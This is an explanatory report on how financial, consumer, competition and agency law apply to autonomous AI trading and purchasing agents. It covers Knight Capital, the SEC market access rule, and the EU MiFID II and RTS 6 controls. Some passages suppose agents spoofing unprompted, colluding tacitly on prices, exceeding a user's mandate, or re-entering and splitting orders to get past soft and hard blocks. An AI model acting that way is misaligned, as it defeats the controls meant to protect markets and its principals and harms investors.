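# Regulating markets in which autonomous AI agents trade and buy

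## What market rules assume about who is trading or buying

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to pursue a goal by taking actions, such as placing orders or making payments, without a person deciding each step. A trading agent decides on or places orders in a financial market. A purchasing agent finds, chooses or buys goods and services, and is usually called a shopping agent when its user is a consumer. An agent's principal is the person or firm it acts for, and its provider is the company that builds it or makes it available. The principal normally sets a mandate, meaning limits on what the agent may do, such as a maximum price.

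By late 2026, ordinary consumers could use AI agents both to trade and to buy, in markets whose rules lawmakers wrote for people and simpler software. Those rules determine what a seller must tell a buyer and who is responsible for a bad trade, and most are based on assumptions about the person making the decision. How well the rules work for agents depends on which of those assumptions are still true.

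### One order and one purchase

An investor who places an order for shares by hand decides whether to trade, which share to buy, how many, at what price and when, then reviews a confirmation screen and presses a button. The broker runs its checks and sends the order to an exchange or a dealer, which finds a seller. In the US, cash and shares change hands one business day later. The human judgment comes before the investor presses the button, and computers have long handled everything after that.

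A trading algorithm, which is any program that sets the terms of orders automatically, shifts some of that judgment to an earlier date. In the simplest case, the program follows a fixed rule written by an investor, such as buying 100 Ford shares on any day the price drops 3%, up to 500 shares in total. The investor chose the share, the size and the trigger when writing the rule, and the program only checks whether the trigger has been met. Anyone who reads the rule can work out what the program will do at a given price. If it misfires, someone either wrote a bad rule or wrote code that did not match it.

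An agent starts from a looser instruction. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) describes a demonstration by Robinhood, a US retail broker, in which the user names the agent, picks a model from OpenAI or Anthropic, and types something like "Buy $200 of Ford stock". That order hardly differs from one placed by hand, since the user still picks the share and the amount. But the same product also accepts a standing instruction to look for opportunities overnight. The agent then picks the share, size, price and timing, so nobody can tell from the instruction what it will buy. The user has chosen a model, funded an account and set a mandate, and may also have kept a final approval step.

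The two kinds of software are hard to separate in practice. Ang (2026), in *Who's trading your crypto?*, quotes Liz Martin of the crypto exchange Coinbase, who points out that algorithmic traders have used machine learning for years and calls agentic trading "the next step". That seems right for professional firms, but the change is much larger for a retail customer who has never written a trading rule.

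A purchase has more human steps for an agent to take over than a trade does. Someone shopping by hand searches, compares, chooses a product and a seller, reads the price and perhaps the terms, enters a card and confirms. The card network then asks the shopper's bank to approve the payment, and the seller ships the product and later receives the money. ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched in November 2026, removes the early steps but still requires the shopper to confirm. *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the user adds a card once, then reviews the items, the total and the card before each purchase and approves it with a check such as Face ID. The card network issues a payment token only after that approval. The token is a stand-in card number with its own expiry date, so neither the agent nor the seller sees the real one.

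Robinhood's credit card for agents also lets cardholders turn off manual approval of purchases. In its May launch notice, Robinhood (2026) gave the example of a collector who tells an agent to buy a new sneaker release in the right size whenever the price falls below $300. With approval turned off, the last decision a person makes is to write the mandate, possibly weeks before the sale, and nobody on the buyer's side ever looks at the seller's page.

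### Four bodies of law and the person each one pictures

Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, told a central bankers' forum that "our frameworks were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" (Banking Exchange, *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules*). She added that keeping a human in the loop for every agent action is unlikely to be realistic. She was speaking about finance, but the remark fits some other areas of law at least as well.

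**Rules for financial markets** protect prices and the people who rely on them. They forbid manipulation and insider dealing, make companies publish what investors need to know, and require brokers and exchanges to check the orders that pass through them. In the US, much of this depends on intent. For example, spoofing means placing a bid or offer with the intent to cancel it before anyone trades against it. When a US jury convicted the trader Michael Coscia of spoofing in 2015, part of the evidence came from the programmer, who testified about what Coscia had asked the software to do. If a user tells an agent only to make money, and the agent starts spoofing on its own, there is no such request to testify about. EU law has less of this problem because its ban on manipulation also covers orders likely to send misleading signals, whatever the trader intended.

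**Consumer protection law** is meant to offset the advantage businesses have over individual buyers. It bans misleading and aggressive selling, requires sellers to give certain information before the sale, and often lets the buyer cancel afterwards. These rules assume a human reader with limited attention. EU law judges whether a practice misleads by its effect on an average consumer who is reasonably well informed and observant, and it requires an online order button to state clearly that pressing it means paying. A warning in large type doesn't help a buyer who never sees the page because an agent is shopping for them. The agent might read all the terms, which few people do, but it might also accept a false claim on the page or favour a seller who pays its provider.

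**Competition law** bars firms from fixing prices together, abusing a dominant position or merging into a monopoly. Its rule on price fixing requires a meeting of minds of some kind. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act requires a contract, combination or conspiracy, and the EU equivalent requires an agreement, a decision by a trade association or a concerted practice. Tacit collusion, in which rivals keep prices above the competitive level without communicating or agreeing, generally falls outside both. That gap mattered less when tacit collusion was hard to sustain among more than a few human rivals. In experiments since then, pricing and trading software has colluded tacitly without being instructed to.

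The law of agency and contract determines who is bound by a bargain. In law, an agent is a person who acts for a principal with the principal's authority. The principal is bound by what the agent does within that authority, and an agent who exceeds it can be liable to the other side. Software cannot fill this role because it has no money to pay damages and no legal standing to be sued. The American Law Institute's standard summary of US agency law treats computer programs as instruments of whoever uses them. Contract law accommodates software more easily than agency law does. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every US state has adopted, allows two programs to form a contract even if no individual reviewed the terms.

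Autonomous trading causes problems when a court must decide what someone knew. In 2020 Singapore's Court of Appeal considered cryptocurrency trades that two fixed programs had made at about 250 times the market price. To decide whether one side had knowingly exploited a mistake, the judges looked at what its programmer knew and believed. That approach works for a program whose author chose the prices it would offer, but much less well for an agent running on a general-purpose model, whose developers had never heard of the trade. It also doesn't settle who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing, which depends largely on payment rules.

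### One faulty agent, or many sound ones

Suppose a user types "Buy $200 of Ford stock" and the agent buys 200 shares. This is a single-agent fault, in which a loss follows from one agent doing something its principal did not ask for. A check on that one agent can catch the error. For example, a pre-trade control, an automatic check that blocks or flags an order before it reaches the market, would catch it if it capped the order's value. Afterwards, the mismatched instruction and action are both on record, and the dispute is over which person or company should bear the loss.

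An interaction harm comes from how agents' actions combine, even though every agent works as designed and stays within its mandate. One form is tacit collusion between pricing agents. Another is herding, in which many traders take the same action at the same time and push prices further than any one of them would alone.

In a simple example, ten trading agents each hold 1,000 shares of a company, priced at $100 each. Each agent is required to limit losses by selling all its shares if the price falls to a set level. That level is $98 for the first agent, $97 for the second, and so on down to $89 for the tenth. Each sale of 1,000 shares lowers the price by $1.

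Bad news takes the price to $98. The first agent sells, which brings the price to $97. That triggers the second agent, whose sale brings it to $96, and so on. After ten sales the price is $88. The news accounted for $2 of the fall and the agents for $10. If the first agent had been the only one in the market, the price would have stopped at $97.

No agent here made an error. A pre-trade control that rejected any order above 2,000 shares would have let all ten through. It is also hard to assign blame, because every agent in the chain was necessary to what came after it. Without the fourth, the price would have stopped at $95, above the level at which the fifth would sell. A circuit breaker, a rule that pauses trading after a large price move, could have halted the fall at any chosen point without anyone having to decide who was at fault.

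The numbers are contrived. Real sell levels are spaced less neatly, and a falling price attracts buyers, who may well stop the chain after two or three sales. Ten fixed algorithms would also produce the same result without any AI. But AI agents might make traders more alike. If thousands of customers run the same few models on the same data, their sell levels could bunch together without anybody planning it.

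Some cases fall between the two categories. If a supplier ships a faulty update to a model that fifty firms use, a single fault makes all fifty misbehave in the market at once. A rule aimed at each firm's own controls would catch this only if the firms could inspect the internals of the model they had bought.

### How far agents had spread by late 2026

Many financial firms use agents, but few let them trade. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (April 2026) found that 52% of the financial firms it surveyed worldwide were adopting agentic AI, including 29% that were only running pilots. Four of the five most common uses of AI of any kind were back-office work.

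A later British survey found wider use of AI agents but very little autonomy. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates UK financial firms, found that 80% of respondents had deployed AI agents, 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy, and fewer than one in ten expected agents to execute trades within a year. *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, relays the results from a Financial Times report of 13 November. Only about 100 firms responded, so the 2% is roughly two firms, and the answers were self-reported. Still, the low figure fits what large institutions were doing. The article names JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater among those that do not let AI decide trades by itself.

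Traders who spoke to St. Clair (2026) for *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts* also sounded doubtful. They thought the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships would keep them in work for a while, though they have an obvious interest in that being true. But a week later, *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited* (Lyudvig, 2026) also reported limited autonomy, even though nearly half the firms in the survey it covered had generative AI in production.

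Retail brokers and crypto exchanges moved faster. Robinhood opened its platform to customers' own agents in May 2026. By early July, customers had opened more than 70,000 agent accounts, according to The Information, which said many were experimenting and some appeared to use the accounts mainly for research. By late September, Robinhood counted over 150,000 agent accounts, equal to about half a percent of its roughly 29 million customers. It also reported that agents use its tools almost 30 million times a day. Most of these uses are probably look-ups, not transactions as Roberts describes them, because the tools include market data and the figure works out to about 200 uses per account per day. Ang reported in October that the crypto exchanges OKX, Binance and Bybit had also added agent trading.

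Most of these products still allow human approval, but they differ in whether it is optional. Robinhood's built-in agents, announced in September, need the customer's approval for each trade by default, but the customer can turn this off. The version for customers' own agents, released in May, came with a notice that orders may go through without the customer's input on each one and that the customer assumes all the risk. On the agent credit card, users can choose to approve every purchase or only those above a set amount, according to The Next Web's *Robinhood is letting AI agents trade stocks and spend money*.

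ChatGPT Wallet is stricter. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a security check for every purchase, and at launch the company offered the wallet only to US subscribers on its Pro plan. Some sellers refuse agents altogether. United Airlines said that same week that it would block them from booking tickets. Constantin reported that OpenAI still expects users to eventually hand purchases over entirely to their agents, within limits on spending, category or time period.

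## Knight Capital and the US market access rule

A trading agent can reach a US stock exchange only through a broker, and the broker that connects to the exchange must check each order first. In 2010, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, adopted the rule that requires these checks. It first enforced the rule against Knight Capital, which lost more than $460 million in 2012 because of a mistake in installing ordinary software.

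### Forty-five minutes in August 2012

Knight was a broker-dealer in Jersey City that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its systems, SMARS, received "parent" orders and split them into smaller "child" orders, which it sent to exchanges and other venues. In the summer of 2012 Knight was updating SMARS for a New York Stock Exchange retail-order programme due to start on August 1. The SEC described what followed in its settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), whose findings Knight neither admitted nor denied.

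SMARS still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. While Power Peg ran, a counter added up the shares traded and stopped the child orders once the parent order was full. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the program and did not retest Power Peg. If anyone had switched Power Peg on after that, it would have kept sending child orders even after the parent order was full.

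For the 2012 update, Knight reused a flag (a yes/no setting on an order) that had once activated Power Peg. Knight meant to delete the old code so that the flag would start the new code instead. Beginning on July 27, it installed the update in stages on SMARS's eight servers, but a technician missed one. Nobody noticed, because Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check.

On August 1, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending child orders after the parent orders had been filled. From 212 small retail orders, SMARS made over 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 a second. The trades covered 154 stocks and more than 397 million shares.

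Knight could have caught the problem before the market opened. From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails that referred to SMARS and described the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the market opened, staff tried to fix the fault by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Power Peg was still on those servers too, so more incoming orders triggered it.

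By the time the orders stopped, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 stocks and sold short about $3.15 billion in 74 others. Its orders also moved market prices, and in 37 stocks the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of all trading. The losses took the firm to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013), and it merged with a rival, Getco, in 2013. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty, less than 3% of the trading loss.

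### What the rule requires

Only certain firms, mostly brokers, can send orders straight to an exchange, and each order carries the firm's identifier. By 2010 some brokers were letting fast-trading customers send orders under the broker's identifier that bypassed the broker's systems. Traders called this "naked" or unfiltered access when the broker ran no checks. A broker could be legally responsible for trades it did not know about.

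The SEC illustrated the danger in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), which adopted the rule. A faulty algorithm sending 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, would send 120,000 orders worth $720 million if nobody noticed for two minutes. The SEC also pointed to the flash crash of May 2010, when prices fell more than 5% in minutes and then recovered.

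Rule 15c3-5, usually called the market access rule, ended naked access by requiring the broker to run its checks before an order goes out. The financial checks must block two kinds of order:

- orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a credit or capital limit set in advance;
- orders that look like mistakes, because the price or size is out of range (for one order or over a short period) or because they seem to be duplicates.

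Other checks cover legal requirements. The broker must block any order that fails a requirement that must be met before entry, such as short-selling rules, and any order in securities the customer may not trade. It must allow only authorised people to access its trading systems, and its surveillance staff must get immediate reports of completed trades.

The broker must keep these controls under its "direct and exclusive control", so it cannot rely on a hedge fund's assurance that the fund runs its own checks. The rule has a narrow exception for customers that are themselves registered broker-dealers. The broker may assign particular controls to such a customer if there is good reason to think the customer can apply them better because it is closer to the person placing the order.

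At least once a year, the broker must review whether the controls work, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

### Why Knight's controls failed

The rule had applied to Knight for about a year by August 2012, and either of the main financial checks could have stopped the disaster sooner.

The first is the capital limit. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the internal account where the unwanted trades collected. The final positions, long and short together, came to about $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times the limit. But Knight had not connected the limit to the system that sent orders, so exceeding it had no effect. Knight's main monitoring tool depended on people watching a screen that did not display the limits, and the tool fell behind when trading was heavy. Senior staff saw the position growing at the open but could not quickly work out where it came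 from, because the account also held trades from other sources.

Knight checked for mistaken orders before they reached SMARS, but the fault was inside SMARS, and Knight had no adequate check on the orders coming out. Comparing the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it would have exposed the problem almost at once. Knight also limited order prices to within 9.5% of the market, but the limit did not cover orders that arrived before the open for the opening auction, as the 212 orders did.

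The yearly review should have found these gaps. Knight's staff mostly listed the firm's existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but did not ask what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. They did not ask this even after an accident in October 2011, when a trading desk used leftover test data to generate live quotes. The accident cost nearly $7.5 million, and Knight fixed only the system involved. In March 2012 the chief executive signed a defective certificate. Because of a drafting error he did not notice, it stated that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, not that its controls complied.

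### When customers bring their own agents

Other companies besides Robinhood have opened accounts to AI agents. Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026) also lists launches at Public in March and at Coinbase and SoFi in June. Roberts reports that eToro, Public and Coinbase let customers connect outside agents through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of linking AI models to other software. Robinhood uses the same standard to connect outside agents.

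Finder reports that Robinhood treats these outside agents as third-party tools and tells customers that it does not control, supervise or audit them. That disclaimer may matter in a dispute over bad advice, but it should make little difference under the market access rule. The broker that sends an order to the exchange must check it, whoever or whatever decided to place it. The broker cannot leave the checks to the agent's developer unless the developer is a registered broker-dealer. If a retail broker passes its orders to a wholesale firm, as Knight's customers did, the wholesaler must check the orders it sends to an exchange.

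The market access rule works fairly well against an agent that fails the way Knight's router did. If an agent gets stuck in a loop and submits the same order thousands of times, the duplicate check or the customer's credit limit should stop it.

The rule can miss smaller errors, such as when the agent in the earlier example buys 200 Ford shares instead of $200 worth. If the user has enough cash in the account, the order is within the credit limit, and 200 shares is a normal size. The broker has no reason to suspect a mistake unless it can also see the user's instruction. The rule's financial limits exist to contain the broker's exposure, and an error can hurt a customer without putting the broker at risk. A cap on the order's value would catch this error, but Robinhood leaves it to users to set one.

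### Ten thousand agents in one minute

Now suppose that none of the agents makes a mistake. A broker has 10,000 customers who each own 100 shares of the same company, worth $50 a share. Each customer has connected an agent that may sell up to $10,000 of shares a day without asking. A worrying headline appears, and within a minute all 10,000 agents decide to sell. Ten thousand is under 7% of the number of agent accounts Robinhood counted in September 2026.

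Each order is worth $5,000, half of what the mandate allows. Together the orders total 1 million shares, worth $50 million. If the stock normally trades 3.9 million shares over a 390-minute day, or 10,000 a minute, the agents are trying to sell 100 minutes' worth of normal trading volume in one minute. The table compares the orders with a plausible set of limits.

| Check | Broker's limit | What arrives | Result |
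|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's credit | Customer must own the shares or have the money | Sale of shares the customer owns | Pass |
| Broker's capital | $500 million across all customers | $50 million | Pass |
| Order size | 10,000 shares | 100 shares | Pass |
| Price | Within 5% of the best current bid | At the best current bid | Pass |
| Orders per customer | 20 a minute | 1 | Pass |
| Duplicates | No repeated orders from one account | One order from each account | Pass |
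| Legal restrictions | No banned securities or improper short sales | Ordinary sale | Pass |

The orders pass the price check even while the price is collapsing, because the check compares each order with the current bid, which is also falling. Comparing incoming with outgoing orders would have exposed Knight's fault, but here it would show no discrepancy, since 10,000 orders come in and 10,000 go out. The broker's surveillance staff would probably spot the cluster in their reports, but only after the trades.

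The limits in the table are invented, and the rule would let a cautious broker add another, such as a cap on total sales of any one stock per minute. But the broker would then be rejecting orders that its customers meant to place, and those with slightly slower agents would be stuck with a falling stock. Customers object to such restrictions. When Robinhood stopped them from buying GameStop shares in January 2021, after its clearing house demanded much more collateral, many sued and Congress held a hearing.

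The cap also works only if the customers share a broker. If they were spread evenly over ten brokers, each broker would see 1,000 orders worth $5 million, which might not look unusual. An exchange's circuit breaker could still pause the stock, because it responds to the price and not to any one broker's orders.

### Is a technology-neutral rule enough?

US regulators hold that existing rules already cover AI. Debevoise's *Agentic AI in Retail Investing* (2025), a law firm's guide for financial companies, sums this up as "New Tools but Same Rules". In December 2025, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry body that oversees US brokers, described its rules as "technologically neutral" in *GenAI*, part of its annual report on oversight. The section on AI agents warned that they might exceed the authority a user meant to give them and that their reasoning could be hard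 to audit. It suggested that firms consider human oversight, records of what agents do, and limits on their actions.

A month later, in the post *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, FINRA's chief regulatory operations officer, Greg Ruppert, described six types of agent that brokers were exploring, including the "trade execution agent", which devises strategies and carries out trades. He added that the post created no new requirements.

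In *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*, from the spring of 2026, SEC chairman Paul Atkins called it a mistake to think that AI needs an entirely new regulatory regime. He said that "firms remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools that they deploy" and that the SEC would not dictate which models they use. But he acknowledged that errors could spread at alarming speed if many firms adopted the same tools.

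The software that nearly destroyed Knight Capital was an order router with an out-of-date function, and a rule written specifically for AI would have missed it. The market access rule covered it because its duties apply to any order that reaches the market, however it was generated. The SEC wrote the rule with high-speed algorithms in mind, and an agent that trades a few times a day is much less demanding.

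The regulators' statements mostly concern agents that brokers use themselves. A broker can log the reasoning of its own agent and put an employee in charge of it, but it can't do either for an agent that a customer has connected from outside. It is also unclear whether the broker has "deployed" such an agent in Atkins's sense. Roberts reports that Robinhood compares acting on an agent's suggestions to asking the internet or a friend, even for the agents it now hosts.

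The developers don't necessarily answer to the SEC or FINRA either. In *Know the Risks of Auto-Trading Services Offered by Unregistered Entities*, FINRA advises investors to make sure that whoever provides their financial services is registered. But AI companies have operated largely outside securities regulation, as Democratic members of Congress Bill Foster and Brad Sherman and five colleagues pointed out in a June letter to Atkins (Foster and Sherman, 2026). They asked when an agent's developer would have to register as a broker or adviser, and whether using an outside agent reduces the broker's own obligations.

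The 10,000 agents are a harder problem for the regulators' position, because there the rule applies fully and every broker complies with it. A technology-neutral rule does not help if its controls are in the wrong place to prevent the harm. But human customers can also rush to sell at once, and nobody expects a broker's pre-trade controls to prevent that. The objection matters only if agents make such rushes more common or much faster, which Foster and Sherman think similar agents might do.

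Stephanie Dempster, a senior director at the broker TradeStation, also called for brokers to update their controls before a crash forces them to (Dempster 2026, *AI's Next Flash Crash?*). Better controls at each broker would help with faulty agents, but would do less about herding across brokers, which no single broker can see.

Foster and Sherman asked the SEC whether it had studied the risk of herding among similar agents, and whether it needed new powers from Congress. They also urged it to revisit a 2023 proposal on conflicts of interest in brokers' predictive software, which the SEC had withdrawn in June 2025. They requested answers by July 31, 2026, but the SEC does not appear to have published any.

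## The EU's algorithmic trading rules under MiFID II

EU law begins with how a firm builds, tests and approves its trading software, while the US market access rule governs the checks on an order just before it reaches an exchange.

These duties come from the second Markets in Financial Instruments Directive, or MiFID II, which took effect on 3 January 2018. They were the first EU-wide organisational requirements for firms that trade by algorithm, according to the journal article *Some professional insights into UK investment firms' efforts to comply*. The directive covers the subject in one article, and the detail is in the European Commission's Delegated Regulation 2017/589 of 19 July 2016, which most people call RTS 6, short for regulatory technical standard.

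### What counts as algorithmic trading

Article 4(1)(39) of *Directive 2014/65/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014) defines algorithmic trading as trading in which "a computer algorithm automatically determines individual parameters of orders", with limited or no human intervention. The parameters include whether to place an order, its timing, price and quantity, and how to manage it afterwards. The definition excludes software that only chooses which exchange to use and software that only confirms or processes trades.

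MiFID II's definition of algorithmic trading is very broad because one automatically set order parameter is enough to meet it. The Finextra blog post *Don't be fooled by statistics* cites everyday tools such as stop orders, which trigger a trade at a set price, and suggests that few traders could claim to use none of them.

An agent that asks permission before each trade can still be trading algorithmically under MiFID II, even though the definition refers to "limited or no human intervention". The European Securities and Markets Authority, which coordinates the EU's national regulators, said in a February 2026 briefing that a person's approval of an order does not change the fact that an algorithm set its terms (ESMA, 2026). If an agent picks the share, size and price and a trader only taps "approve", the order is algorithmic. If the software only suggests an opportunity and the trader enters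 the order by hand, the order is not algorithmic, provided no algorithm executes it either.

This distinction is a little odd, because a trader who retypes an agent's suggestion exactly has used no more judgment than one who taps a button. But retyping slows the agent down to human speed, which removes some of the danger.

Most AI agents will probably not count as high-frequency traders, a narrower category with stricter record-keeping rules. To qualify, a firm must, among other conditions, send an average of at least two messages a second in one instrument, or four across a trading venue, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Algorithmic trading in commodity derivatives*.

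### From first test to kill switch

Article 17 of MiFID II requires a firm's trading systems to be resilient and subject to limits. They must not send erroneous orders or "create or contribute to a disorderly market". RTS 6 breaks these requirements into a series of steps.

A firm must test an algorithm in an environment separate from live trading before using it. The tests must ensure that the algorithm behaves as intended, does not contribute to disorderly trading and keeps working in a stressed market. The firm must also check that the algorithm communicates properly with the exchange. A person designated by senior management then authorises the launch, and the firm sets initial limits on the number of instruments the algorithm may trade, the number and value of its orders, its positions and the number of venues it may use.

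A substantial update requires new tests and a new sign-off. For every material change to the software, the firm must record what changed and when, who made the change and who approved it. These steps should prevent lapses like Knight Capital's failure to retest Power Peg.

Once the algorithm is live, every order must pass the firm's pre-trade controls:

- price collars, which block orders outside a set price range;
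- maximum values and volumes for an order;
- a limit on the number of messages sent to an exchange, including changes and cancellations;
- a throttle, which disables a strategy after a set number of repeated executions until a designated employee turns it back on.

The firm must also set limits on market and credit risk. It must monitor its algorithms in real time, with systems that raise an alert within five seconds of a problem. At Knight's rate of trading, the alert would have come within roughly 7,500 trades. Knight's staff would still have had to act on it, and they missed the warnings they did receive.

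The kill switch must let the firm immediately cancel any or all of its open orders on every venue. Cancelling orders does not affect shares the algorithm has already bought, so RTS 6 also requires a plan for shutting the algorithm down without disrupting the market and for managing its remaining positions.

Once a year the firm must assess all of this and write a validation report, which its internal auditors check and senior management approves. As part of the assessment, the firm tests whether its systems can handle twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months.

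A firm that engages in algorithmic trading must notify its home regulator and the regulator of any exchange where it trades as a member. It does not have to submit each algorithm for approval, which makes EU law lighter in this respect than some registration schemes elsewhere. But the home regulator can at any time demand a description of the firm's strategies, limits, controls and tests.

### Agents that belong to customers

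These duties fall on investment firms and other members of trading venues, not on a retail customer who runs an agent or the developer of the model inside it.

The law is clearest where a firm gives a client direct electronic access, which lets the client send orders straight to a venue under the firm's trading code. The firm must vet the client's systems, strategies and finances beforehand and reassess the client's systems and controls every year. The client's orders must pass through controls that only the firm can set, much as in the US. Both are responsible for compliance if the client is an EU investment firm; otherwise, ESMA holds the firm providing access solely responsible.

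Most retail customers do not have this kind of access. A related EU regulation excludes anyone who cannot control the exact fraction of a second at which an order enters the market, and a person using a broker's app normally cannot. When one market participant's algorithm generates an order and another firm executes it, ESMA treats the executing firm as engaging in algorithmic trading. ESMA's example involves two firms, but if the same reasoning applied to retail customers, a broker with 100,000 connected agents would be responsible for testing software it had neither chosen nor seen.

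If the reasoning does not apply, nobody has a duty to test those agents, though their orders would still go through some checks before reaching the market. A broker whose own software splits or times customers' orders must run the full set of pre-trade controls on what it sends, and ESMA expects even firms with no algorithms to have controls against erroneous orders.

### Tracing an order to an algorithm

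To make full use of a kill switch, a firm must know which program is causing a problem, so RTS 6 requires it to know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is behind each order. Separate rules make that information available to regulators. When a firm reports a trade, it must name the person or algorithm responsible for the investment decision and the one responsible for the execution, according to Finextra. Trading venues keep similar codes in their order records.

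Suppose a portfolio manager decides to buy a million shares and a program divides the purchase into small orders. The transaction report contains the manager's code for the decision and the program's code for the execution. If an AI agent makes the decision, its code replaces the manager's, and an investigator can find every trade the agent decided on.

The code identifies an algorithm within one firm. Each firm assigns its own codes, so if forty firms build agents on the same AI model, their reports will contain forty unrelated codes, none of which would reveal the common model.

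Article 48 of MiFID II and a companion standard, RTS 7, also impose duties on trading venues. Venues must have enough capacity for peaks in trading, give members a place to test their algorithms, and require members to certify that they have tested their algorithms to avoid creating disorderly trading. They must also be able to reject orders outside set limits and operate circuit breakers. A venue's order book shows orders from all its members, but not activity on other venues.

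### What ESMA added in 2026

A flash crash in the Nordic markets on 2 May 2022 led to the February briefing. A Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but created a basket worth $444 billion. Citigroup's controls blocked part of it, but an algorithm began selling the rest and sold about $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order. The trader had been able to dismiss a pop-up listing hundreds of warnings without reading them all.

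National regulators examined firms' pre-trade controls in 2024. They found that most firms had such controls but applied them in different ways, not always robustly. In response, ESMA distinguished hard blocks from soft blocks. A hard block stops an order, and the trader cannot override it or avoid it by splitting the order. A soft block is a warning at a lower threshold, which the trader may override, preferably with a deliberate step such as re-entering the order. Firms must have hard blocks, and ESMA strongly recommends soft ones.

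Soft blocks are designed for a person to read the warning. An AI agent that receives the warning can enter the order again. It might also split an order that hits a hard block, without intending to evade the rules, because smaller orders are an obvious way to finish the job. ESMA's approach to a related problem would help. It expects a firm to apply its limits to the original order as well as the pieces and, when an algorithm does the splitting, to check the running total, a check that Knight lacked.

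According to ESMA, a firm that buys an algorithm remains "fully and solely responsible" for compliance. It must understand how the algorithm works, have access to test records, and be able to suspend the algorithm without the supplier's consent. If the firm cannot meet a technical requirement itself, it may rely on a contract in which the supplier promises compliance, but the firm still answers to the regulator.

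ESMA acknowledges that neither MiFID II nor RTS 6 specifically addresses AI, and it recommends using two existing duties to fill the gap. Firms must complete annual self-assessments, and ESMA says regulators should look at how firms take AI into account in them. Compliance staff must also have a general understanding of their firm's algorithms, so ESMA concludes that the algorithms should be explainable and that firms must be able to explain how AI affects their decisions. ESMA also tells firms to consider the risks of AI-generated trading signals when they design pre-trade controls, even if a conventional program turns the signals into orders.

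The EU's AI Act adds little to these rules. Its heaviest obligations apply to uses it classifies as high-risk. Algorithmic trading is not on that list, although ESMA notes that the list is subject to annual review. An agent that deals directly with people may trigger a duty to tell them they are dealing with AI. The Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to document their models' abilities and limits for companies that build on them. This documentation could be useful to a trading firm, but it is no substitute for a test of trading behaviour.

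The briefing is not binding, and firms do not have to explain why they depart from it, but they are unlikely to ignore it. In *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, the law firm CMS advises clients to treat the briefing as a clear statement of what supervisors expect. The Central Bank of Ireland (2026) drew firms' attention to it in April in a publication under the same title.

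### The UK's inherited version

Britain kept RTS 6 when it left the EU and has hardly changed it. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) amended its copy in October 2025 as part of a package that, according to its *Handbook Notice 134*, did not change policy or scope. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which regulates banks, updated cross-references in its part of the exercise, according to CMS's *MiFID Org Reg Moved to FCA and PRA Rulebooks*.

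The FCA has put more effort into enforcing the standard than into rewriting it. Its review of ten trading firms, published in August 2025, found shortcomings in governance, testing, deployment and market abuse surveillance, according to Linklaters' *FCA finds shortcomings in algorithmic trading controls*.

Larger changes are coming to the neighbouring rules. In July 2026 the FCA proposed moving provisions of RTS 7, the standard for trading venues, into its own rulebook. A final decision is due in the first half of 2027 (A&O Shearman, *UK FCA consults on equity market transparency and considers market structure developments*, 2026). New rules for trade reports will apply from April 2028 and cut the fields from 65 to 52 (HSF Kramer, *Daily FSR Update 3 August 2026*, 2026).

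### A model that changes every month

A small trading firm in Paris might build an agent that reads company news and trades 200 European shares. The firm writes the agent's instructions, its connection to the exchange and its risk limits. The agent's judgment comes from a general-purpose AI model that the firm rents from an American developer, which replaces the model with a new version every month. The agent may therefore interpret a profit warning differently in March than it did in February, even though the firm has changed nothing.

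Each new version is almost certainly a material change under ESMA's definition, which covers any modification that may alter an algorithm's behaviour or risk profile. ESMA's examples include retraining or modifying machine learning components. A firm could hardly know that an update is too minor to matter without testing it, and ESMA warns that small changes can add up to a material one if nobody checks them.

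There is some room for argument about when firms must retest. ESMA states that firms must test after each material change, but it introduces its list of examples as cases in which it would be good practice to "consider" retesting. RTS 6, which is binding, requires new tests after a "substantial update" but does not define the term.

If the firm does retest, it has to control when the model changes. If the developer swaps the model without notice, the agent will be trading on an untested version before anyone in Paris knows. The firm therefore needs a contract that lets it stay on a fixed version while it tests the next one. If testing takes ten of the 21 working days in a month, the firm will always be about half a month behind. If testing takes six weeks, it will have to skip versions, and it could be left without a tested one if the developer withdraws old versions quickly.

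Keeping a record of changes is a smaller problem. The firm can record when it adopted the new version and who approved it. But RTS 6 also requires the name of the person who made the change and a description of it. The change was made by a group of engineers at the model's developer, and the description may be a short release note about better coding and fewer refusals.

A firm can still test a model that someone else built, because RTS 6 is mostly concerned with what an algorithm does, and the firm can observe that without seeing inside the model. It can give the agent old news and prices and check the orders it produces. However, the model's training data may cover the events being replayed. It probably includes hundreds of articles about how the crash of March 2020 ended, for example, so the agent may trade better in a replay of that crash than it would in a new one. Invented scenarios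 avoid this problem, but someone has to make them realistic.

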